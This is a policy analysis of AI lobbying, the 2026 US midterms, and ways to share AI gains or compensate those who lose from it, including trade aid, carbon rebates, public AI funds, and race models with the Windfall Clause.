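OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the watchdog POGO. POGO puts their lobbying spending since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026. The companies' own figures add up to less for the quarter.

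| Company | Lobbying, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million |

The last three add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference from POGO's total to Nvidia using a definition of lobbying from tax law, while the other two use the one in the lobbying law. Lobbying spending is rising whichever total is right. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays figures from the Financial Times.

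The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta's figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Google and Microsoft spent about $6.5 million and $5 million in the first half of the year, about the same as in previous years. But these companies lobby on many subjects, so their totals are a less precise measure of lobbying on AI.

Election spending on AI isn't all against regulation, as the two largest AI networks show. But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that all of the money was on the side of no regulation.

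| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter rules | Light federal rules |
| Funders | Amodei and other safety advocates | Brockman, Andreessen and other investors |
| Spending in 2026 | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

NDTV Profit reported these figures, and Public First supplied its own total. Sledge reports that Anthropic has also given millions to a non-profit connected to Public First on the condition that it not use the money for elections. The industry has spent money on both sides, which suggests that its companies are not united in wanting to block rules.

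### What the midterm elections showed

The November 2026 midterm elections, halfway through Trump's term, tested whether this money could protect the industry. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

Many of the candidates behind Leading the Future's success rate of 41 in 48 ran in safe seats and would have won anyway. The newsletter writer Molly White describes this as a strategy of backing likely winners to gain their loyalty and improve the success rate. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), she looks at competitive races and finds that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups lost nine of the 12 decided by the day after the vote. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

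However, those figures are weak evidence about AI money. More than $64 million of the money counted came from the cryptocurrency industry and went to a single race, for the Senate in Ohio. The AI groups mostly stayed out of competitive races in the general election, which received only 5% of their direct spending up to late October, according to Sledge. One exception was South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

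The race that drew the most AI money was a party primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the author of the state's AI law, and he lost. Bores later described alliances with the worst parts of the industry as "kryptonite" for a campaign. Miller and colleagues describe him as buried by the industry's money, but Public First spent $15 million to support him. He may have lost because the attacks worked, because the support was ineffective, or because voters preferred another candidate for reasons unrelated to AI.

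Money can also influence politicians without deciding an election, since a legislator who sees what happened to Bores may avoid the subject. In 2026, though, politicians seem to have feared voters too. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork, who campaigns for regulation, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be more afraid of voters on this issue than of pro-AI spending. The behaviour of some winners supports his claim. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed.

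#### Whether people voted on AI

Two polls differ widely on how much AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that only 1% named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share for any option, Mills reports. The results are compatible if the first question let people call many issues important and the second made them choose. In a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for an organisation Bores founded, AI also ranked last of 13 issues, even though half of the voters thought it was moving too fast (Gold 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

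In 41 local ballot contests over data centres, the side opposing development won 40, despite the issue's low salience. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. A voter who cares more about housing costs than AI has to choose between them when electing a representative, but can vote on data centres separately in a local ballot measure. The burdens of a data centre also fall on the people who vote on it, which isn't true of a frontier model.

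Opposition to data centres may have helped Democrats in the congressional races as well. The researchers who wrote for Talking Points Memo surveyed 1,000 adults in August. Among those who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But people may have come to oppose data centres because Democratic candidates did, and a survey taken at one time can't rule that out. Only 13% of respondents gave a broad distrust of AI or its industry as a reason for opposing data centres, while 28% mentioned the environment.

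### From a majority to a law

A president who opposes limits can stop a law that most voters want. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, so the 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to pass a law on AI. Leading the Future's spokesman Jesse Hunt mentioned this rule after the election. If Trump vetoed the law and everyone voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including around 30 Republican representatives and at least 11 Republican senators. With a president willing to veto, the industry can block a law by keeping a little over a third of one chamber on its side, even if it loses most races.

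Trump has also tried to stop state laws. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without a dissenting vote. Then the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate. Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Supporting the bill clearly didn't keep him from winning, though the result doesn't prove that his voters cared about it.

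Lawsuits can have a similar effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. But states do not always give way. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had asked him to veto it.

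A Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on frontier AI, in July 2026. It covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The original text would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Audits and reports might reveal a dangerous model, but none of these duties would slow the development of a model that appears safe.

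Some obstacles come from within Congress. Lau and colleagues cite a report that several incoming Democratic committee leaders were lobbying against a special House committee on AI because it would take over part of their committees' work.

### Whether policy follows the rich

The claim that American policy follows the wishes of the rich rests heavily on *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They compared 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002 with the opinions of middle-income people, affluent people (those at the 90th income percentile) and organised interest groups. The government adopted about 18% of changes that a fifth of affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four-fifths supported. Once Gilens and Page accounted for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, the views of middle-income people made almost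 no difference.

Critics have attacked the study's statistics and conclusion. Peter Enns and Omar Bashir argued in separate papers that it understated the influence of the middle class. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that rich and middle-income majorities agreed on about 90% of the policies. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got what they wanted 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

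Gilens and Page reply that agreement is different from influence, because a middle class that gets its way only when the rich happen to agree has no protection when their interests diverge. Their critics have shown that this happens less often, and with less one-sided results, than the original paper suggests, but 185 cases are too few to settle how much influence each group has when they disagree.

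The dispute matters less for AI, because surveys find only small class differences in support for slowing or banning advanced AI. People at the 90th income percentile are well paid, but they don't own frontier AI companies. If policy followed affluent voters, it would probably be more cautious than it is. Gilens and Page's more relevant finding is that business groups had substantial influence of their own, while groups representing ordinary citizens had much less.

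Popular proposals also often fail. In their data, even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI down, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*. It is therefore normal in American politics for a federal law with that much support not to pass, and this doesn't by itself show that AI money blocked it.

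### Where the chain breaks

In the United States, the main obstacle to turning opinion into policy used to be that few people chose a candidate because of AI, though most wanted more caution. The ballot measures and the midterms have partly changed this, at least on data centres, and many newly elected Democrats have promised to act. The harder step now is turning a majority in Congress into a law that the president would sign. Another obstacle is the content of the bills. Voters have restricted data centres near their homes, and legislators have written transparency rules, but neither limits the pace of frontier AI.

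Unequal gains help block policy. They give a few people the money to fund campaigns and a strong reason to do so, and they gave six company heads a place at the White House when the government wanted safety promises. They may also shape what the president sees as the national interest, since the Associated Press reports that Trump views AI as an engine for the stock market, where wealthy people own most of the shares.

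But politicians often favour faster adoption even where there are no AI fortunes to defend. Support for enablement and investment was the most common response in most of the 33 countries that Chueri and Törnberg studied, though very few of those countries have a frontier AI company. Competitiveness and innovation made up 38% of the AI opportunities their politicians described. Foreign companies can lobby too, but a government that wants growth and fears falling behind can welcome AI without being lobbied.

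Rivalry with China also discourages the United States from slowing AI development. Even if every American owned an equal share of OpenAI and Anthropic, a president could still refuse to slow down alone for fear that China would not follow. Voters seem less convinced by this argument. In a 2024 poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach to moving as fast as possible. But the question described the careful option as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which made it hard to reject, and it didn't ask what people would do if China moved ahead.

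On this evidence, unequal gains probably make limits harder to pass, but rivalry with China, the desire for growth and the difficulty of passing any American law might block them even without rich donors. The Congress that meets in January 2027 will help separate some of these causes. The distribution of gains will look more important if a bill with real limits stalls because members of both parties who received AI money oppose it, and rivalry will look more important if the bill passes both chambers and Trump vetoes it because of China.

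## Compensating those who lose: evidence from carbon prices, trade and AI proposals

People who expect to lose from a policy have reason to fight it, and compensating them is one way to win their support. In principle, this can work whenever the total gain exceeds the total loss. Suppose a technology would bring 60 people €10,000 each and cost 40 others €8,000 each. In total, the winners gain €600,000 and the losers lose €320,000. If the winners pay the losers €340,000, shared equally, each loser ends up €500 better off than before and each winner keeps more than €4,300, so both groups can support the technology.

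A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks separately proposed a weaker test, which a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The technology in the example passes this test even if the winners pay nothing, but the 40 losers would then have good reason to oppose it.

For compensation to work, the money must exist in a form that a government can collect, it must reach the people who lose, and those people must believe beforehand that it will come. Belief matters because the losers usually give up their chance to block the policy before they receive anything, and the winners have less reason to pay once the policy is in place.

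Trust in promised compensation matters even more when people don't know whether they will lose. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that a majority can reject a policy from which a majority would gain. Suppose 40 voters in 100 know that a policy will bring them €1,000 each. Of the other 60, 20 will also gain €1,000 and 40 will lose €1,000, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 60 expects to lose €333 on average, so they vote the policy down, although 60 of the 100 voters would have gained from it. If the 40 certain winners each paid €600 into a fund for the losers, each uncertain voter could expect to gain €67 and might vote in favour. Workers who can't tell whether AI will replace them are in a similar position to the uncertain voters, and an offer of compensation changes their vote only if they trust the fund.

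### Paying people to accept AI, or to accept limits on it

Compensation could serve two opposite purposes in AI policy. An adoption bargain pays people whom AI harms, such as workers who lose their jobs, to accept its spread. A restraint bargain pays people who would lose from limits on AI to accept those limits. The second group includes employees and shareholders of AI companies, data centre builders, towns that expect tax income from data centres, and customers who would wait longer for better tools or treatments.

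Compensation is easier to fund for a bargain to adopt AI than for one to limit it, because AI that raises output creates income to tax. A limit lowers output compared with what it would have been. It also reduces the chance of catastrophe, which may be worth far more to people than the lost income, but governments can't tax that benefit. Compensation for a limit would have to come from general taxation or from a charge on the AI that the limit still allows.

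Some losses would also be very large. OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). If a limit on AI cut that value by 20%, compensating the shareholders in full would cost $280 billion, or more than $800 for every American. Governments don't normally compensate investors when safety rules reduce a company's value, and voters would probably object if they did. A realistic deal to restrain AI would therefore pay workers and towns but not company owners, who would remain opposed unless they feared the danger themselves.

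### When a tax can leave every worker better off

Jackson and Kanik calculate the taxes an adoption bargain would need. Their model taxes the workers who build AI, whose wages rise fastest, and pays the money to workers whom AI can replace. The table uses their formulas for a simple case in which the two groups are the same size and only the builders can work in the AI sector. When firms first start using AI, both groups earn 100 and AI productivity is 1.

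| AI productivity | Wage of replaceable workers | Wage of AI builders | Tax on builders that keeps replaceable workers at 100 | Tax on builders that gives both groups equal pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 71 | 141 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 33 | 300 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |

When productivity reaches 4, a 25% tax takes 50 from each builder and restores a replaceable worker's income to 100. The builder still has 150, 50% more than at the start. As AI improves further, the tax rate needed to restore the worker's income falls, because builders' wages keep growing while the shortfall can never exceed 100. If the government instead wants to share the gains equally, the rate has to keep rising.

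The bargain is harder to finance at first if one firm controls AI. The firm charges more for AI and sells less of it, which slows the fall in replaceable workers' wages but also shrinks the economy. In the same example at a productivity of 4, replaceable workers earn 69 and builders 144. The firm makes a profit of 24 for each pair of workers, less than the 31 each replaceable worker has lost. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation, profits cover the loss only when productivity reaches about 5.9. Until then, the government must also tax the builders. If it taxed only the builders, they would keep about 113, compared with 150 under competition. Capping the price of AI at the competitive level would restore the lost output, but Jackson and Kanik doubt that governments would do this.

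In the model, teaching some workers to build AI while it is still displacing workers raises their own pay but does not change the wage gap between AI builders and other workers. This is because the cost of AI falls along with the builders' wages. Retraining therefore helps those who complete it and does little for those who don't.

These results assume that people work just as much however heavily the government taxes them, so real taxes would raise less. The two-group version also has no shareholders in a competitive AI industry, although Jackson and Kanik say the same logic applies to owners of scarce chips, energy or land. They do not consider catastrophe, but their numbers illustrate why restraint is harder to fund. If a rule held productivity at 1 when it would otherwise have reached 4, each replaceable worker would earn 50 more and each builder 100 less. The replaceable workers could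 not compensate the builders out of their gain, so the rule's safety benefits would have to make up the difference.

### Trade: help for workers who lost their jobs to imports

Adoption bargains have their longest record in trade agreements. In 1962, the US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for retraining and extended income support for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers, unions or employers applied to the Labor Department, which investigated whether imports or moving production abroad had contributed to the layoffs.

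Yotam Margalit's *Costly Jobs* (2011) used plant-level data on trade-related layoffs to study presidential elections. Voters punished the president's party more for job losses caused by foreign competition than for other job losses, especially when firms had moved the jobs abroad. Between 2000 and 2004, this effect was smaller in places where the government had approved more of the affected workers for help.

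This suggests that compensation can reduce anger at a policy, though places with many successful applications may have differed in other ways, such as having better-organised unions. Margalit also measured votes for the president, not support for trade. In *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc (2021) measured demand for trade limits more directly. They found that American communities that had received more of this help later made fewer requests for protection against imports.

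Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US programme for workers displaced by trade, did some good for those who received it. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compared workers whose applications happened to go to lenient or strict investigators. Those who got the help earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years, though the yearly gain had faded to almost nothing by the end. But most of the people whom trade hurt never received it. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, found that in areas hit by Chinese imports, spending on disability, retirement and medical benefits rose far more than spending on trade assistance. Congress let the programme's authorisation lapse in 2022, and the Labor Department stopped deciding on new applications. Imports continued, as workers who doubted the promise of help would have expected.

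The trade evidence probably applies best to layoffs caused by AI. The Labor Department could often trace a factory closure to imports. But an office that hires three people instead of five after buying an AI system lays nobody off, and the two people it didn't hire may never know why. A programme that requires proof of the cause would miss them.

### Carbon prices: money back for accepting a limit

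A carbon price resembles a restraint bargain because it makes a harmful activity more expensive and raises money that the government can return to the public. France raised fuel taxes in 2018 without returning the money to drivers. Yellow Vest protesters blocked roads that November, and the government cancelled the next increase.

In early 2019, Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed about 3,000 French people to find out whether the public would accept a fairer version of the carbon tax. *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022) reports the results. The proposed tax of €50 per tonne of carbon dioxide would have added about 11 cents to a litre of petrol, and each adult would have received €110 a year. A couple who burned 1,000 litres a year and heated their home with electricity would have paid roughly €110 more and received €220.

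Only about 10% of respondents approved of the carbon tax, and 70% rejected it. Douenne and Fabre estimated that about 70% of households would gain financially, yet 64% of respondents expected to lose and only 14% expected to gain. Most also doubted that the tax would help the environment or treat poor people fairly. When the researchers gave people estimates for their own household, those who opposed the tax tended to dismiss estimates that they would gain. People who came to believe that they would not lose, or that the tax would work, became much more likely to approve, so the opposition was mainly due to disbelief. The survey took place within months of the protests, when distrust of the government was unusually strong.

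Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found the same three concerns in *Fighting Climate Change* (2022), a much larger survey of more than 40,000 people in 20 countries. Support for climate policies depended mainly on whether people thought a policy would cut emissions, whether it would spare poorer households, and whether their own household would lose. The researchers also showed short videos to randomly chosen participants. Videos explaining how policies worked and who could benefit raised support in many countries, while videos describing the harm done by climate change did not raise it everywhere. If AI is similar, a campaigner who only describes the danger leaves out what people most want to know, which is whether a limit would work and who would lose from it.

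Even when governments do pay compensation, people may not believe they are receiving it. Canada introduced a national carbon charge with a household rebate in 2019, and most households were expected to receive more than they paid directly. In *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing*, Matto Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) surveyed people there and in Switzerland, which also pays a rebate. Many didn't know they received one, and those who did tended to underestimate it. One plausible reason in Canada is that the rebate first came as a credit on the annual tax return, while the charge was on every fuel bill. Telling people the true amount raised support modestly in Switzerland and may have lowered it among Conservative voters in Canada, where views depended more on party loyalty than on household finances. Canada abolished the consumer charge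 in 2025.

Payments seem to work better when they go to a small group that knows it will lose. In 2018, Spain's Socialist government agreed with unions to close most of the country's coal mines in return for early retirement, retraining and investment in mining areas. Diane Bolet, Fergus Green and Mikel González-Eguino (2024), in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*, found that the Socialists' share of the vote then rose in coal-mining municipalities compared with similar places. The miners had their own negotiators and a written agreement, which made the promise easier to believe. Many of the mines were also about to lose their subsidies under European rules, so the miners gave up less than workers in a thriving industry would have.

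### What politicians and companies have proposed for AI

The AI proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly offer adoption bargains. They differ in where the money comes from, who controls it, and how easily somebody could later take it away.

#### Public stakes and dividends

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public should own half of each of the largest American AI companies. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* reports that the bill covers data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics, and that companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI work. A sovereign wealth fund (a government-owned investment fund) would hold the shares. Roll Call (2026) reports that the fund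 would pay dividends to taxpayers and support education, health care and housing.

Sanders puts the fund's value at $7 trillion. An initial dividend of 5% a year would come to about $1,000 a person, according to *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026). The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and the United States has about 340 million people. But the payment depends on share prices that already assume very large future profits, and if the companies paid out little cash, the fund would have to sell shares every year to cover the dividend.

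The fund in Sanders's bill is modeled on those of Norway and Alaska, which invest oil money. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* puts Norway's fund at $2.3 trillion and Alaska's usual payment at $1,000 to $2,000 a year for each resident. Norway and Alaska took part of the income from a resource under their own territory, whereas the bill would take existing company shares from private owners, who would certainly challenge it in court.

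Universal payments also do little to make up for a lost job. A $1,000 dividend replaces 2% of a lost $50,000 salary. Goldman Sachs estimates that about 15 million American workers could lose their jobs during a ten-year transition to AI, according to Financial Express' *Tech layoffs are surging*. That averages 1.5 million a year, and the $350 billion spent on the dividend would instead give each of them more than $230,000. Universal payments may still be more popular and harder to abolish, because everyone receives them.

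#### Company offers

Companies have offered much smaller stakes. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund in October 2026, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund could pay groups of people directly, and Anthropic gave job losses as one example of a problem it might address.

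The promise is weaker than a legal right because additions are at the board's discretion and Anthropic will own the fund outright. At the announcement, Anthropic had not yet disclosed the baseline or the fund's governance, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Elon Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public instead.

CoinGape also reports that OpenAI had discussed offering the government a 5% stake, and that President Trump replied "I might" when asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. His model was a 2025 deal in which the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat. A similar stake in an AI company would give the public some of the profit but little control.

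#### Taxes, and payments to neighbours

A bill introduced around the start of September 2026 would put an excise tax on AI tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that the tax would fund work in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment. Because an excise tax is charged on each unit sold, it would raise money even from companies that lose money. It would also make AI more expensive and discourage people from using it. In Jackson and Kanik's model, this is a defect because it shrinks the gains that the government wants to share, though it is an advantage for anyone who wants AI to slow down.

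*The AI Age Requires Inequality Insurance*, a Project Syndicate article written at the end of 2023, proposed that tax rates on high earners rise automatically once inequality passes a threshold. Workers would not have to wait for a future legislature to act, though one could still repeal the rule.

Trump wants companies to pay a "dividend" to communities near data centres. He wrote that he had seen very unpopular projects become extremely popular after a financial deal, according to TVN24's *Trump chce, by firmy płaciły "dywidendę" za centra danych*. He gave no details of the payments and no evidence beyond his own observation. It is plausible that payments would increase support, since many opponents of data centres object to their electricity bills, which a payment can offset.

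#### Sharing ownership before the losses come

These promises may not be kept once AI has made its owners much richer. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning argue that by the time a large redistribution becomes necessary, the owners may be powerful enough to avoid the taxes and everyone else too weak to make them pay. Employers who no longer need many workers have less reason to compromise with them, and a state that no longer depends on taxing wages has less reason to respond to workers' demands.

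They therefore recommend spreading income-earning assets and skills early, which they call predistribution. In one of their examples, a trucking company contributes shares to a public fund in return for permission to run driverless trucks, and its drivers receive both shares and help finding new work. Because the company contributes the shares while it still needs permission, the drivers don't have to rely on its goodwill later. Early ownership doesn't fully protect people, because those who need cash may sell their shares cheaply, and shares in a single trucking company may become worthless.

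### What Americans think of the proposals

In June 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about forcing AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public fund, and 69% supported the idea. Support was still 64% when respondents learned that it came from Bernie Sanders, according to Realtid's *Amerikaner stöttar förslag om att tvinga till sig AI-aktier*. Many proposals lose more than five points when a partisan name is attached.

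Seven in ten French people rejected a carbon tax that would have left most of them better off, while about seven in ten Americans supported a far more radical transfer. The most likely explanation is that the two taxes appear to fall on different people. Drivers see a carbon tax at the petrol station, whereas a tax on AI shares seems to fall only on a few rich owners. But many Americans own some technology shares through their pensions, and support might fall if opponents told them so.

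The same survey found 89% support for making AI companies publish internal results, TechRadar reports. Respondents could favour both the fund and the disclosure rule, so the poll doesn't show whether a share of the profits makes people more or less willing to accept safety rules.

### Whether compensation would help to limit AI

None of the AI proposals above pays anyone for accepting limits. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause work on advanced models until the government set up a review system. The pause would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes the bill's new department and criminal penalties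 at length but mentions no help for workers or towns that would lose income.

Sanders's two bills would also work against each other. If a pause cut the value of AI shares by 30%, each citizen's annual dividend would fall from about $1,030 to about $720. Voters with a stake in AI might then resist limits, consistent with the earlier calculation that people who share in the gains accept more risk. According to Realtid, critics of the fund, including some who want stricter rules, warn that a government that owns AI companies would have a financial reason to favour them rather than regulate them. Norway taxes oil income at 78%, saves much of the proceeds for the public, and still looks for new oil fields.

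Public ownership could instead help restrain AI development if it came with control over the companies. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, an announcement from the senator's office, argues that the public must be able to slow AI down, and McNeal reports that an independent commission could block company decisions that hurt Americans. Whether the commission used that power would depend on who appointed its members and on whether they saw their job as earning dividends or preventing harm.

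A charge on AI could both limit the technology and fund compensation, as a carbon price does. Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on AI and the government charges 20%. If customers kept buying as much, the charge would raise $40 billion, or about $120 a person, which is close to the dividend that the French respondents did not believe in. If the charge slowed AI, it would raise less. It would also not stop a company from training a dangerous model with investors' money.

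Only part of the climate evidence applies to AI. The disbelief would probably carry over, because it came from distrust of governments, which is not confined to fuel taxes. But limits on frontier AI would mostly keep people from getting something new, such as a better assistant next year, and people usually resent that less than a higher bill. The general public may therefore need little compensation. Workers at data-centre sites and in AI companies would lose present income, as the Spanish miners did, and a written agreement with them would be the closest match to what worked in Spain. In trade, help for displaced workers seems to have reduced the demand for protection. Help for workers displaced by AI could likewise reduce their demand for limits and split the coalition described earlier.

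No study cited here tested whether promised compensation changes support for AI safety rules. The automation experiments described earlier come closest, but they measured whether people wanted redistribution, not how a promise of payment changed their views on limits. Researchers could test a restraint bargain by describing the same limit on frontier AI to two randomly assigned groups and telling only one group that workers and towns near data centres would receive guaranteed payments. They would also need to ask whether people believed the promise.

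## Sharing gains between companies and between countries

The payments discussed so far would go to workers, towns or the general public. Competitors can also share gains with one another, so that a company or country that falls behind in AI still receives something when a rival succeeds. Expecting a share gives each competitor less reason to take risks to win.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts this idea into a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level then determines the outcome for everyone, because the AI succeeds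 with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. They call e "enmity", which measures how much a loser minds another team's victory. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams compete with µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A team that lowers its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to 59.5%, so its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut safety, and both keep cutting until a further cut gains them nothing.

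To find that point, suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s, so the gain is e × s × ε/µ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway, or ε/2. The two are equal when

s = µ / (2e).

In the example, s is 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster and each team can expect a payoff of only 0.25. Both teams would do better with complete safety, but neither can choose it alone.

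Now suppose the winner must give a third of the prize to the loser. If both teams are completely safe, each still expects 0.5. A team that lowers its safety to 0.9 expects 0.357 from winning and 0.135 from losing, a total of 0.492, so it no longer gains by cutting safety. Sharing reduces the difference between winning and losing from the whole prize to a third of it, but the winner would still lose two thirds of the prize in a disaster.

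| Share the winner gives the loser | Safety | Chance of disaster | Each team's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 44% | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 25% | 0.38 |
| One third | 1.00 | 0% | 0.50 |

Sharing gains with the public had the opposite effect in the earlier calculations, where people with a share accepted more danger. The effects differ because citizens compare a risky AI with no AI, while a racing team compares its own victory with a rival's. The same money may therefore make a competitor more cautious but make voters more willing to accept fast development.

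Sharing works less well when teams know more about each other. If both teams know exactly how capable the other is, the chance of disaster in the example is 67% without sharing and 42% when the loser gets a third. The leader then only needs to stay slightly ahead, but it takes more risk when a rival is close. More teams also make the race more dangerous. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 80%.

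The model also assumes that everyone agrees on the danger. Nobody has measured enmity between real AI companies or governments, and some enmity has little to do with money. A government that fears a rival's military dominance may not feel much safer even if it receives a third of the profits.

### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal for committing AI profits in advance is the Windfall Clause. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggested that AI companies promise, before any of them has a serious prospect of extremely large profits, to donate part of any such profits. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed the proposal in a full report of the same name. The donations would benefit humanity broadly, not the company's rivals. The original purpose was to share wealth and help people who lose their jobs.

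The amount would depend on a company's profit as a share of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. As with an income tax, each rate would apply only to the profit within its band.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of that profit donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | 1% |
| 1–10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In an example set in 2060, a company that earns $5 trillion when gross world product is $268 trillion would owe $488 billion a year, just under a tenth of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues assume that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of ever earning that much, discount the payments at 10% a year, and estimate the expected cost of signing at about $650 million. Discounting from 2060 to 2019 in the usual way gives about $1 billion. Either figure is small for a large technology company, so they think directors could sign without breaching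 their duty to shareholders.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the pledge to the race model. Even though rivals receive no money, the clause can slow the race if companies value the causes that receive the donations. The winner then keeps less, and the loser gets some satisfaction from where the rest goes. If companies pledge a share τ of the prize and regard the donation as d times as bad as a disaster, the clause multiplies enmity by

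(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

In the main example, two companies know each other's capabilities, µ is 2 and enmity is 0.5. The model's formula gives a 23% chance of disaster without a clause. If the companies pledge the whole prize, the chance falls to zero, and they are better off as long as d is below about 0.4. Bova and colleagues also find that companies have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. A leader so far ahead that it can already choose complete safety would only lose money by signing.

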